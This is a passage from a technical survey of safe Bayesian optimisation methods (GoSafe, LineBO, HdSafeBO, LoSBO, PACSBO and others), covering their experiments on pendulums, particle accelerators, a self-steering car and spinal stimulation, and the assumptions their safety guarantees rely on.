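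This requires knowing which states each backup can recover from, where a state is the system's condition at a given moment, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. GoSafe therefore learns a set of safe pairs, each with a configuration and a starting state, in three stages. It first runs ordinary SafeOpt from the usual starting state. When that stops making progress, it tests safe configurations from other starting states to find out how far the system can stray and still recover. Finally, it tries configurations from anywhere in the range. During these trials it monitors the state and, if the state reaches the border of the region known to be recoverable, switches to a configuration that is safe from there. If a trial ends without a switch, GoSafe adds its configuration to the safe set, and ordinary SafeOpt can then explore the new region.

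The researchers tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm, where the controller has to keep the pole upright. They tuned two gains between 0 and 1 and required the pole and the arm to stay within 90 degrees of their target positions. They ran 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, global stage. Most of the global trials ended early with a switch to the backup, but one eventually revealed a separate safe region, which contained a slightly better controller than the original one. The pole never fell in any of the runs.

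Constrained expected improvement found a similar controller far sooner, in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but with 10 and 7 failures. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers gave this method a length-scale ten times longer to speed it up, which also made the model more confident about untried gains. It still gives an idea of how many more trials it takes to avoid failures. GoSafe needed well over 100 trials for a slight improvement, on a system that can run a trial in seconds.

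To step in on time, GoSafe needs several things that SafeOpt does not. It needs measurements of the state during the trial, frequent enough to catch a failure as it develops. The proof assumes continuous monitoring, but the pendulum's state was reported 50 times a second. In the 20 milliseconds between two reports, a pole falling at 5 radians per second moves 0.1 radians, so GoSafe has to switch to the backup some distance before the border. Baumann and colleagues say that this margin must suit both the speed of the system and the sampling rate. GoSafe also needs a backup that works from the current state, not just from the usual starting state. And it can find the best configuration overall only if that configuration keeps the system inside the recoverable region for the whole trial. Otherwise GoSafe will interrupt the trial and record it as a failure.

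Some limits on a live AI service fit this pattern. A growing request queue gives operators some warning before users see long delays, and they can switch back to the old configuration in that time, provided it can also clear the backlog. There is no such warning when a filter threshold lets a harmful answer through, because the user has read the answer before anyone can measure the violation.

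## The Swiss free-electron laser: tuning up to 40 settings

The quadrotor and pendulum experiments each tuned two numbers, but the Swiss Free Electron Laser (SwissFEL) has hundreds of adjustable parameters. It accelerates electrons and sends them through rows of magnets called undulators, where they emit extremely short X-ray pulses for experiments in biology, medicine and materials science. Operators retune it when users need a different kind of pulse or when the machine drifts. Retuning takes time away from the experiments, and a bad configuration can send stray electrons into delicate equipment.

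Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues tuned up to 40 of these parameters at once in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019). Their method, LineBO, replaces one search through the whole space with a series of searches along straight lines.

### Why more settings make safe search harder

SafeOpt computes confidence bounds for every configuration on a grid, which had 10,000 points for the quadrotor's two gains. With only 10 values per setting, 10 settings give ten billion configurations and 40 settings give $10^{40}$. According to Kirschner and colleagues, the grid makes SafeOpt difficult to apply with more than three settings.

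SafeOpt also has to search for the edge of the safe set, and with many settings almost all points in the set lie on its edge. Suppose the safe set is a block 10 grid points wide in every direction. With one setting, 2 of the 10 points lie on the edge. With 10 settings, 89% of the points do, and with 40 settings, 99.99% do.

Each trial also covers a smaller share of the space when there are more settings. In the running example, a single trial that returned $g = 1.0$ made everything within a distance of 0.092 safe at $\beta = 2$. With one setting, that is 18% of the range. With two settings and the same length-scale, it is 2.7% of the square. With five it is 0.003% of the space, and with ten about one part in nine billion, so a few dozen trials would still cover almost none of it.

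Assuming a longer length-scale would make each trial more informative about distant settings. Stenger and colleagues report that this works well for ordinary Bayesian optimisation with many settings. But it conflicts with safety. Two random configurations of 40 settings, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, are typically 2.6 apart. For a trial at one to be informative about the other, say with a kernel value of one half, the length-scale must be about 2.2. With that length-scale, the single measurement in the example would be enough to certify moving any one setting across its entire range. According to the same review, safe studies mostly choose short length-scales. A safe search in many dimensions therefore has to stay near its earlier trials or assume something more about the system.

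### Searching one line at a time

LineBO repeats five steps:

1. Fit the GPs for the objective and the safety measurements to all trials so far.
2. Choose a direction, meaning the proportions in which to change the settings together.
3. Take the line through the best configuration found so far in that direction, up to the edge of the allowed range.
4. Run SafeOpt along the line until it has found the line's best safe point to within a chosen precision $\epsilon$.
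5. Move to that point and go back to step 1.

The safe set on a line is an interval, so SafeOpt only has to expand it at two ends, and a few hundred grid points are enough. The GPs still take all the settings as inputs, so trials on earlier lines improve the predictions on later ones.

Operators can also check a search along a line on a simple plot, which they can't do for a 40-dimensional safe set. The SwissFEL software plotted the measurements, predictions and limits along each line during the search. An operator who saw that the model was too smooth could shorten the length-scale before the model caused a violation.

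The paper compares three ways to choose the direction. Choosing one at random takes no trials, but the direction usually isn't steep. With $d$ settings, the squared slope along it averages $1/d$ of the squared slope in the steepest direction, so with 40 settings the typical slope is about 16% of the steepest.

Changing one setting at a time gives the same average. This method did well on many of the test functions, which Kirschner and colleagues attribute to less variation between runs and to symmetries in the functions. It is weaker when settings interact. For example, if larger batches are safe only with a larger memory share, the safe region runs diagonally, and a search that changes one setting at a time can take only short steps before it reaches the edge.

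The gradient-based version uses trials to find a steep direction. It takes small steps around the best configuration, in directions that are plausibly steepest according to the GP, and then follows the slope of the updated prediction. In the experiments this took $2d$ trials per line. With 40 settings, that means 80 trials before each line search begins. Kirschner and colleagues used this version on the laser.

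### What the convergence results promise

There are two theorems, both for random directions. They assume a known kernel and a known bound on the RKHS norm, as SafeOpt does, and they assume that the search of each line succeeds to within $\epsilon$. The first says that after $K$ lines, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap to the best configuration anywhere is at most of the order of

$$\left(\frac{1}{K}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)^{\frac{2}{d_e-1}} + \epsilon$$

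where $d_e$ is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the objective really changes. Free-electron lasers have some redundant parameters, so $d_e$ can be much smaller than the number of settings, and LineBO doesn't need to know it. If $d_e$ is 5, halving the first term takes four times as many lines. If it is 40, halving takes roughly 740,000 times as many. The global guarantee is therefore of practical use only when few directions matter.

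The second theorem is about getting to the bottom of a valley (the paper minimises its objective). Suppose that the search is already in a region where the objective is shaped like a bowl, with curvature between $m$ and $M$, and that it stays there. Then the expected gap after $K$ lines is at most

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{Md}\right)^K \times \text{initial gap} \;+\; \frac{\epsilon M d}{m}$$

For a perfectly round bowl and 40 settings, the first term halves every 28 lines, or every 280 trials at ten trials per line. The second term also grows with $d$, and here it is 40 times the precision of each line search.

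Neither theorem accounts for the safety limits. Each line search is safe under SafeOpt's usual assumptions, but a series of safe lines is not guaranteed to reach everything SafeOpt could reach. LineBO can go straight to the best configuration only if every point on the way is safe, which is certain if the safe set is convex. Kirschner and colleagues give the counterexample of a U-shaped safe set, where SafeOpt can follow the bend but LineBO can get stuck. They don't expect this to matter much in practice if there are no violations close to the optimum. In simulations, the safe version of LineBO clearly beat SafeOpt and a SafeOpt variant designed for more settings, though the results depended strongly on the starting point.

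### Fifteen minutes at the laser

For the real machine, experts chose 5 to 40 parameters, including the currents of the focusing magnets, the beam's position and the undulator configuration. The objective was the energy of the X-ray pulses. The laser fires 25 pulses a second, and each trial averaged ten of them, so a measurement took under half a second.

The researchers put the machine out of tune by hand, then ran LineBO and Nelder-Mead twice each from this starting point. Nelder-Mead, a standard method at accelerators, moves a small cluster of trial points towards better results without using a statistical model. LineBO improved faster and ended at a higher pulse energy. The researchers also compared LineBO with and without the safety constraint. The safe version stayed within the limit and converged better, because the limit kept it out of poor regions. After 600 trials, which took about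 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than with the operators' previous configuration.

The main safety constraint in these tests was a minimum pulse energy, which matters because other researchers may be using the beam. The monitors for stray electrons were unavailable for technical reasons, so a violation meant a dim beam, not a damaged machine. The quadrotor crash showed that a minimum on the objective is not enough to keep a machine safe.

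The evidence for 40 settings is a single successful run. According to the paper's conclusion, the safe version tuned up to 40 parameters, but the method given in the caption to the 40-parameter run is plain LineBO. The run is good evidence that Bayesian optimisation can improve 40 settings on a real machine, but weak evidence that it can do so safely.

The number of trials matters as much as the number of settings. If a service took an hour to measure each configuration, 600 trials would take 25 days.

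### Shorter steps at a proton accelerator

*Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) reports a more demanding test at the same Swiss institute, on the High Intensity Proton Accelerator, which produces a 1.3-megawatt beam. Protons that stray from the beam hit the equipment, and an automatic system shuts the beam down if any of many signals exceeds its limit. The optimiser had to satisfy 224 of these limits in every trial while reducing total proton loss. Where a signal had a separate warning level, the researchers used that as the limit, so that a small violation wouldn't stop the machine.

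Their version of LineBO limits the size of each step. Each round starts with $2d$ trials in a small ball around the best configuration. The next ten trials lie on the line through the old best configuration and the new one. Every trial must stay within a distance of 0.1 of the current best estimate, with each setting scaled from 0 to 1. This distance combines all settings, so if 16 settings change equally, each can move by at most 2.5% of its range.

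Small steps help because the feedback systems that keep an accelerator's beam stable may not be able to follow an abrupt change. The optimiser also has to wait for these systems to settle before it can measure anything. In a test with five settings, a version without the step limit took about 1.5 times as long to finish.

Small steps also protect against errors in the GP model. If a safety measurement has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, a step of length $\eta$ can change it by at most $L\eta$, whatever the GP predicts. With $L = 5$ and steps of 0.1, the next step is safe from any configuration with a margin above 0.5.

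In the running example, suppose the user sets the length-scale to 0.4 but the right value is 0.1. After the trial at $x = 0.5$, the GP would certify configurations up to 0.18 away, where the true chance of breaking the safety limit is 43%. A step limit of 0.1 reduces this chance to 23%, and a step limit of 0.05 reduces it to 3.4%. So a step limit makes a bad length-scale less dangerous, but only if the step limit is short compared with the distance over which the system changes.

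The researchers needed the protection because they set $\beta$ to 1, which gives each signal a 16% chance of exceeding its limit at the edge of the safe set. To compensate, they chose a short length-scale of 0.2 and, in the five-setting test, treated each limit as 10% lower than it was.

With the step limit, the search may never leave a local optimum, because small steps around the current best configuration won't reach a better one that lies beyond a stretch of worse ones. Kirschner and colleagues suggest using several starting points, or lifting the step limit during line searches, if progress stalls. After an unsafe trial, the updated model may also not identify any safe configuration within one step, and the search then has to go back to an earlier configuration. They saw no loss of performance from the step limit in their experiments.

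They compared the method with Nelder-Mead and with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples a group of configurations, then samples the next group closer to the best ones.

| Test | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 settings, weak beam | Nelder-Mead | over a limit in trials 2 to 4, shutdown in trial 12 |
| | LineBO without safety constraints | shutdown in trial 19 |
| | CMA-ES | over a limit in trial 12, no shutdown |
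| | safe LineBO, short steps | no shutdown, fastest improvement |
| 16 settings, full beam | CMA-ES | shutdown after 50 trials |
| | safe LineBO, short steps, one setting at a time | shutdown after 110 trials |
| | safe LineBO, short steps, estimated direction | two complete runs, no shutdown |

The shutdown after 110 trials shows that safe bounds and short steps can fail even when used together. That test used an earlier set-up without the 10% margin, and it merged all 224 signals into one constraint on the worst signal at each configuration. Merging saves computation, but the worst of many smooth curves has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another, and a GP with a smooth kernel predicts kinks badly. The researchers name these poor predictions as one likely cause of the shutdown, and noise in a signal already close to its limit as another. Operators of a live service may be tempted to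 merge their limits in the same way, for example by tracking only the worst delay across all types of request.

The researchers also returned to SwissFEL, this time with 16 loss monitors merged into one constraint. They tuned the beam's target positions (10 according to the text, 24 according to a caption). LineBO with and without the step limit and CMA-ES all reached a similar pulse energy, but without the step limit the energy often dropped during the search. Short steps are therefore preferable while other people are using the beam. No losses occurred, so the test gives little information about safety.

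A full round takes $2d + 10$ trials for $d$ settings, which is 42 for 16 settings. A budget of 30 trials covers a full round only if there are 10 settings or fewer.

### Additive models, embeddings and trust regions

Other methods assume some structure that makes the problem smaller. An additive model treats the function as a sum of parts that each depend on a few settings, such as

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1, x_2) + f_2(x_3, x_4) + \dots + f_{20}(x_{39}, x_{40})$$

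With 10 values per setting, the model then has to learn 20 tables of 100 values instead of one table of $10^{40}$. This adds the assumption that settings in different groups don't interact. Missing an interaction in the objective reduces performance somewhat, but missing one in a safety constraint is more serious, because two changes that are each harmless alone could break the limit together. For example, putting batch size and memory share in separate groups would miss such an interaction.

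Embedding methods search over a few combinations of the settings, on the assumption that only those matter. REMBO, a well-known example, picks a random subspace, but the user has to know in advance how many dimensions the subspace needs. Knowledge of the system can shrink the search much further. Stenger and colleagues cite a robotics study that used simulations to design a kernel, which reduced the search from 50 parameters to 2.

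In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024) combine an embedding with a safety guarantee. Their method, HdSafeBO, needs an isometric embedding, which preserves the distances between configurations. The usual kernels depend only on distance, so if the embedding is exact, a GP in the small space gives the same predictions as one in the large space, and a configuration is equally likely to be safe in both. Such an embedding can come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, or from a neural network trained to preserve distances, though the network does so only approximately. Wei and colleagues warn that an imperfect embedding could lead to unsafe trials, and recommend checking the distances beforehand.

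The guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. Each trial is safe with probability at least $\alpha$, which the user chooses. A configuration qualifies if $\mu + \beta\sigma$ for the safety measurement is at least 0, where $\beta$ satisfies $\Phi(\beta) \le 1 - \alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.9$, $\beta$ is −1.28, so $\mu + \beta\sigma$ is an ordinary lower bound. For any $\alpha$ below 0.5, $\beta$ can be positive, and the method will then try configurations that are more likely to be unsafe than safe under its model. Even with $\alpha = 0.9$, the chance of completing 30 trials without a violation can be as low as 4%.

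Wei and colleagues tested HdSafeBO on random functions with 1,000 settings and an effective dimension of 40. SafeOpt couldn't expand its safe set. With 500 trials, including 200 initial ones, HdSafeBO found better configurations than LineBO and four other methods, and 81% of its trials were safe, against 77% or 78% for the others. It still broke the limit in about one trial in five, which makes it unsuitable for a hard constraint.

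In a second test, a simulated arm with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The controller had 3,575 parameters, and the other methods made no progress when tuning all of them. The researchers recorded muscle activity during the task and found that five patterns described it, which reduced the number of parameters to 325. HdSafeBO then learned the task more efficiently and with fewer unsafe trials than the other methods.

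The method's only test outside a simulation was on a patient with paralysed legs and electrodes implanted at the spinal cord. Each configuration had 17 numbers, one for each of the 16 electrode contacts and one for the strength of the current, and the aim was to activate one muscle group without the others. The search started from 132 configurations based on clinical experience. Of 504 further trials over a month, three were unsafe, causing large leg movements but no pain or injury. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscles. The clinicians had restricted the range of configurations, which may account for much of the safety. Wei and colleagues say that the method could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

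HdSafeBO also uses a trust region, a box around the best safe configuration that limits where the next trial can be. The box doubles in size after a series of improvements and halves after a series of failures, and an unsafe trial counts as a failure. It resembles the accelerator's step limit, except that the box adapts to the results. This approach relies on a good configuration being near the starting point, or at least on a chain of improvements leading to one.

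A trust region doesn't make a search safe by itself, because the region may start out large. TuRBO, a widely used trust-region method, has no safety constraint. *Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (2020) left TuRBO out of a comparison on a real pendulum because its early behaviour was too unpredictable.

### The number of settings in practice

Most people tune far fewer settings than these methods allow. The vast majority of the hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed tuned fewer than ten. Research on high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation typically tunes more than 100, but in simulation. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search in High-Dimensional Systems via Automatic Domain Selection* (2020), for example, tuned 48 gains of a simulated quadcopter, but its hardware test was a pendulum.

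The review names a 2021 study by Fröhlich and colleagues as the highest-dimensional hardware case its authors know of, but doesn't give the number of dimensions. This is probably the published version of the pendulum study that left out TuRBO and tuned the last layer of a small neural network. The review also lists the 2019 SwissFEL paper, which tuned up to 40 settings, among its hardware studies, so the pendulum study can be the highest-dimensional only if that layer had more than 40 weights.

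The better-supported figures for safe tuning are lower, at 16 settings for the proton accelerator, where one of three safe runs ended in a shutdown, and 17 for the patient study. More recent hardware tests of safe methods have involved even fewer settings. *PACSBO* (2024) tuned two gains of a pendulum controller, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) worked with a pendulum controller that has four. An operator with 30 trials would do best to choose a handful of settings first and leave the rest unchanged. Even at SwissFEL, where a trial takes a second or two, the experts picked at most 40 settings out of hundreds.

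## Pendulum and car controllers: what the guarantee assumes

SafeOpt guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no trial in the whole run will break the limit. This guarantee depends on assumptions, few of which an operator can check. Studies of these assumptions have mostly used small problems, such as tuning two gains to balance a pendulum or three to steer a car.

Three of these assumptions decide how large $\beta$ has to be: the safety measurement has a finite RKHS norm under the chosen kernel, the user knows a number $B$ at least as large as that norm, and measurement errors behave as the noise model assumes. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, quote the formula that most proofs now use:

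$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

The noise must produce large errors no more often than a normal variable with standard deviation $R$ would. As before, $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that $t-1$ measurements could give about the function. The norm bound $B$ is an added term, so each extra unit of $B$ widens the safety margin by one standard deviation.

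This formula requires the GP to assume a noise variance $\lambda$ of at least 1, and $\gamma$ is hard to calculate. Fiedler and colleagues therefore recommend a version that uses the trials actually run:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Half of the log-determinant is the information those trials gave. In the running example, $\lambda$ is 0.01 and $R$ is 0.1. After one trial the determinant is 101, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the formula gives $\beta = B + 3.3$. The formula in the 2016 proof, which does not divide by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, gave $B + 1.0$. A function that reaches 1 needs $B$ to be at least 1, so $\beta$ must be at least 4.3. The lower bound at $x = 0.55$ is then −0.17 instead of 0.43, and the search has no new configuration to try.

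The guarantee also requires the starting configuration to actually be safe, but the algorithm doesn't check this. If a live service's current configuration already breaks a limit that nobody has measured, the search will start from it anyway.

### Why the norm is hard to bound

For a weighted sum of kernel functions, $f(x) = \sum_i a_i k(x, x_i)$, the norm is

$$\|f\|_k = \sqrt{\sum_i \sum_j a_i a_j\, k(x_i, x_j)}$$

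A function's norm is large when the function changes a lot over a short distance. With the running example's kernel, which has a length-scale of 0.2, a function that equals 1 at both $x = 0.5$ and $x = 0.55$ can have a norm as low as 1.01. A function that falls from 1 to −1 between those two points has a norm of at least 8.1. If the same fall is spread over a distance of 0.2, the norm can be as low as 2.3.

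Safety limits often lie close to such drops. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by a number $a$ at each step. With $a = 0.9999$ the system settles down, and with $a = 1.0001$ it drifts away exponentially. Similarly, in the simplest queueing model, waiting times on a server double when the load rises from 90% to 95% of capacity.

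Measurements alone cannot provide the bound. They show how far the function has risen or fallen between trials, which gives a minimum for the norm, but the function may change more sharply where nobody has measured it. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while that safety depends on this bound.

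If the chosen length-scale is too long, there may be no value of $B$ that is large enough, because a function with a finite norm under a squared-exponential kernel may have no finite norm under the same kernel with a longer length-scale.

### What happens when β is fixed at 2

In practice, people set $\beta$ to a constant instead of calculating it. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier SafeOpt implementation that computed $\beta$ from a valid bound. The quadrotor studies used 2, GoSafe used 3 and a 2022 study used 4. A constant can work well, as the quadrotor flights showed, but the proof no longer applies.

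To test whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10. For each function they drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel to each set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the prediction everywhere. On average, the function left this band in 27% of cases, but the rate varied greatly between functions. According to the paper's description, the measurements covered only a quarter of the range over which they checked the band, which must have made the function leave it more often.

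A function can leave the band in places where SafeOpt would never run a trial, so the researchers also ran the algorithm. The table gives results for 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions, again with a norm of 10. Final performance is the height of the chosen configuration above the limit, as a percentage of the best possible height.

| Version | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
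|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.9% |

With $\beta = 2$, about one run in 25 broke the limit overall, though for one function 2,862 of 10,000 runs did. Some operators might accept the overall rate, but someone tuning a real system has only one function and cannot tell beforehand whether its rate is much higher.

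The three rows with a value for $B$ show what Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, the original algorithm with $\beta$ computed from the second formula above, here with $\delta = 0.01$. With $B$ set to the correct norm, it caused no violations, but it failed to start in 30% of runs, presumably because no new configuration qualified as safe. Doubling $B$ as a precaution raised the failure rate to 68%. An operator who doesn't know the norm therefore can't just pick a large $B$, and violations return if $B$ is too small.

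Fiedler and colleagues treat adjusting $\beta$ until the violations stop as a different problem, because under a hard constraint the trials used to adjust it would have to be safe too.

In the paper's tests with wrong kernels, the GP's length-scale mattered more than the type of kernel. When the length-scale was four times too long, the paper reports violations in 12.57% of runs. It gives a lower rate, 943 in 10,000, for the worst single function, which is impossible, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Using a squared-exponential kernel for functions from a rougher Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance as long as the length-scale was right.

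### LoSBO: safety from a maximum slope

The second remedy removes the GP from the safety decision. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, or LoSBO, needs two numbers from the user: a Lipschitz constant $L$ and a bound $E$ that no measurement error ever exceeds. After a trial at $x_{t-1}$ returns $y_{t-1}$, the safe set becomes

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{\, x \in D : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1}, x) \ge h \,\}$$

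The rest of SafeOpt stays the same. It still uses the GP to choose which safe configuration to try next, but a bad GP can now only waste trials.

Suppose that in the running example $E$ is 0.2 and $L$ is 10. The first trial, at $x = 0.5$, returned 1.0. The true margin there is at least 0.8 and cannot reach zero in a distance of less than 0.08, so 0.45 and 0.55 are safe. The second trial, at 0.55, returned 0.9. The true margin there is at least 0.7 and can fall by at most 0.5 on the way to $x = 0.6$, which leaves at least 0.2, so 0.6 joins the safe set. Adding 0.65 as well would require a trial at 0.6 to return at least 0.7.

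This reasoning uses no probabilities, so Fiedler and colleagues call the guarantee deterministic. If the starting point is safe and $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is safe, whatever the kernel or $\beta$. But a trial can be unsafe if either number is wrong. For example, if the function can actually change at a rate of 20, the margin at $x = 0.6$ could be −0.3.

The noise bound fits many real measurements poorly. Normal noise has no maximum, so an operator has to choose a cutoff $E$. If $E$ is three standard deviations, a reading would be too high by more than $E$ in 0.13% of trials, which gives a 4% chance of at least one such reading in 30 trials. Averaging many requests makes large errors rarer but doesn't reduce the largest possible error. Repeating a trial helps LoSBO only if the new reading is higher, whereas a GP becomes more certain with every repetition.

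If a safe trial's true margin is close to zero, noise may push the reading below the limit and set off an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to prevent such false alarms, and did so in their experiments, though this makes the safe set smaller. They also show that the proof still holds if the noise bound varies with the configuration and over time.

LoSBO performed best in the table, but the researchers calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for a real system. Estimating $L$ from trials doesn't solve this, because those trials would already have to be safe. Tokmak and colleagues argue that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating the norm. Fiedler and colleagues claim only that engineers can judge $L$, since it is a rate of change and they may have physical knowledge or a good simulator. This is a real advantage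 for a car, but it is less clear who could judge how fast the rate of harmful answers can change as a filter threshold moves.

LoSBO also has no proof that it finds the best reachable configuration, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it sometimes would not. A variant, LoS-GP-UCB, extends the method to more settings. Each trial shows that a ball of configurations around it is safe, and the variant searches these balls one by one for the highest upper confidence bound, so it needs no grid.

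### Steering a car within two limits

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, used the method on an Opel Astra that steered itself around a test track at up to about 55 kilometres per hour. They tuned up to three settings of the steering controller, and each trial was one lap. The objective combined the average and the largest deviation from the planned path.

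The first safety constraint required the car to stay within two metres of the path. The second required its rate of turn to stay below 0.2 radians per second after the software simulated a one-metre error in the car's position on the longest straight. The second constraint was necessary because some controllers follow the path closely through the bends but oscillate on the straight.

With several constraints, a configuration counts as safe only if it passes LoSBO's test for every one, so the strictest constraint limits how quickly the search can expand. In the car experiments, $L$ for the rate of turn was 1.5, with the settings scaled from 0 to 1. If the noise bound was 0.1, as in the paper's simulations, then even after a lap with no turning following the disturbance, LoSBO would count only settings within 0.067 of the one tested as safe.

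The car never stopped between laps, so the algorithm had to choose the next configuration before the current lap was over. It added the GP's prediction to the data as a temporary result, which is enough to update the uncertainty, but used only completed laps for the safe set. In simulations with two and three settings, this version found better controllers than one that waited for each result. A live service whose measurements arrive late could use the same method.

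The researchers first tuned one setting for 15 laps, which improved the objective by 70%. They then tuned all three for 13 laps, starting from a point found in the first run, and improved it by a further 28%. The car broke neither limit, even though a communication fault sent some false measurements to the optimiser during the tests. Menn and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but a false reading can exceed any noise bound, and the proof does not apply when that happens.

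It is also unclear whether the car needed the new method, because the multi-constraint version of SafeOpt broke no limits either in 100 simulated runs for each number of settings. Better evidence against SafeOpt comes from earlier studies that Menn and colleagues cite. A 2019 study by Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann tuned one setting of an autonomous racing car with safe Bayesian optimisation and recorded some violations, though Menn and colleagues do not give the cause. In two controller studies from 2021, they attribute the violations to poor estimates of the GP's parameters, which the researchers re-estimated during the run. SafeOpt's safe set depends directly on those parameters. LoSBO can re-estimate the parameters freely.

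### Estimating the norm from data

Other methods keep the norm and try to learn it during the search. The norm of the GP's mean approaches the true norm from below, so using it as the estimate could lead to unsafe trials. *PACSBO* (2024) therefore trains a small neural network to estimate the true norm from the norm of the GP mean and a measure of how densely the trials cover the range. The network is trained on artificial functions with known norms.

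A second step checks the estimate by generating many random functions that pass through the measured points, allowing for noise, and calculating their norms. The estimate must exceed their average norm by a statistical margin. In one example with a true norm of 1, this required an estimate of at least 5.71 after 5 trials, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The method is therefore most cautious in the early trials, when caution most limits the progress of a 30-trial run.

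Instead of a known bound, the method assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. Whether they do depends partly on the limit on their random coefficients, which the user has to choose. According to the paper, some functions violate the assumption, especially those with a very large norm when there are few trials. If an estimate keeps failing the check, the method multiplies it by a safety factor, which the user also chooses. The theorem covers only the norm estimate, and the paper leaves a proof of safety for the whole search to future work. On a real Furuta pendulum, the method ran 15 trials without a failure.

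Tokmak and colleagues provided a safety proof in 2025 by assuming instead that the norms of the real function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The real function's norm is then unlikely to exceed nearly all the others. With 1,000 random functions and the paper's settings, the method can discard almost 80 of the largest norms and use the largest remaining one as $B$.

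This gives a bound that is high enough with a probability of at least 90%. That statement has a confidence of 99%, because the 1,000 functions are a random sample. With a $\delta$ of 1%, the guaranteed probability of a run without violations is 89%. The bound was too low for only two of 200 artificial test functions, but the researchers generated these in much the same way as the comparison functions, so the assumption was close to true by design.

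Both methods also estimate separate norms for small regions around the trials. If a function is steep only in unsafe regions that the search will never enter, a smaller local norm allows larger steps. But the data do not show a sudden drop just beyond the tried configurations, and the estimate will allow for one only if the random functions include such drops.

On the pendulum, the 2025 method improved two gains over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe. In simulation, it also safely tuned policies with up to eight settings. SafeOpt often broke the limit in these simulations when the guess for $B$ was small, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when it was large.

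Tokmak and colleagues concede that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real system, and that their assumption amounts to a Bayesian prior. This changes what the guarantee means. In SafeOpt, the probability is over the measurement noise, and the guarantee holds for any function that satisfies the assumptions. With the estimated norm, the 89% is an average over the functions that the generator might have produced, so it can be correct and still be far too optimistic for the particular system being tuned.

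### Noise and functions by simulation

The usual noise model also excludes heavy-tailed measurements, where extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Network delays are one example named by Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. Their method assumes that one can draw samples from the noise distribution, whatever its shape. Before each update it draws a number of errors and uses the largest as the bound $\bar\epsilon_t$ for that trial. For a single measured function, it needs enough samples $m$ that

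$$(1-\nu)^m \le \frac{6\kappa}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

where $\nu$ is the permitted chance that the real error exceeds the bound and $1-\kappa$ the confidence in this statement. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, as in the paper, that is 71 samples for the first trial and 135 for the thirtieth. Drawing them costs almost nothing, because they come from a computer.

The multiplier then depends on the combined size of these bounds:

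$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\eta}}\,\sqrt{\bar\epsilon_1^{\,2} + \dots + \bar\epsilon_t^{\,2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the noise variance that the GP assumes, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a number below 1 that depends on where the trials were. Allowing for the worst error every time makes $\beta$ large. With the normal noise of the running example, it would reach about $B + 15$ after 30 trials. The noise theorem is also weaker than it looks, because $\nu$ applies to each trial, not to the whole run.

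The method still needs $B$, which the researchers set to 1 in all their experiments. In an artificial example with heavy-tailed noise, the method stayed safe while a standard method broke the limit, but they had configured the standard method for errors of around 0.00001, when the real ones could be thousands of times larger. The only robot was a simulated arm, which completed 200 trials with normally distributed noise and no violations. An operator would have to obtain the noise distribution, for instance by running the current configuration many times. That would be enough only if other configurations are equally noisy.

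*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) extends sampling from the noise to the function itself and uses no norm. It treats the unknown function as a sum of fixed building blocks with random weights. In each round, it draws many such functions, adjusts them to fit the measurements, and uses the lowest and highest values at each configuration as the confidence bounds. The number of functions needed rises with the size of the grid. For 100 configurations, one objective and one constraint, the theorem requires more than 4,000 functions to keep the risk at 10%.

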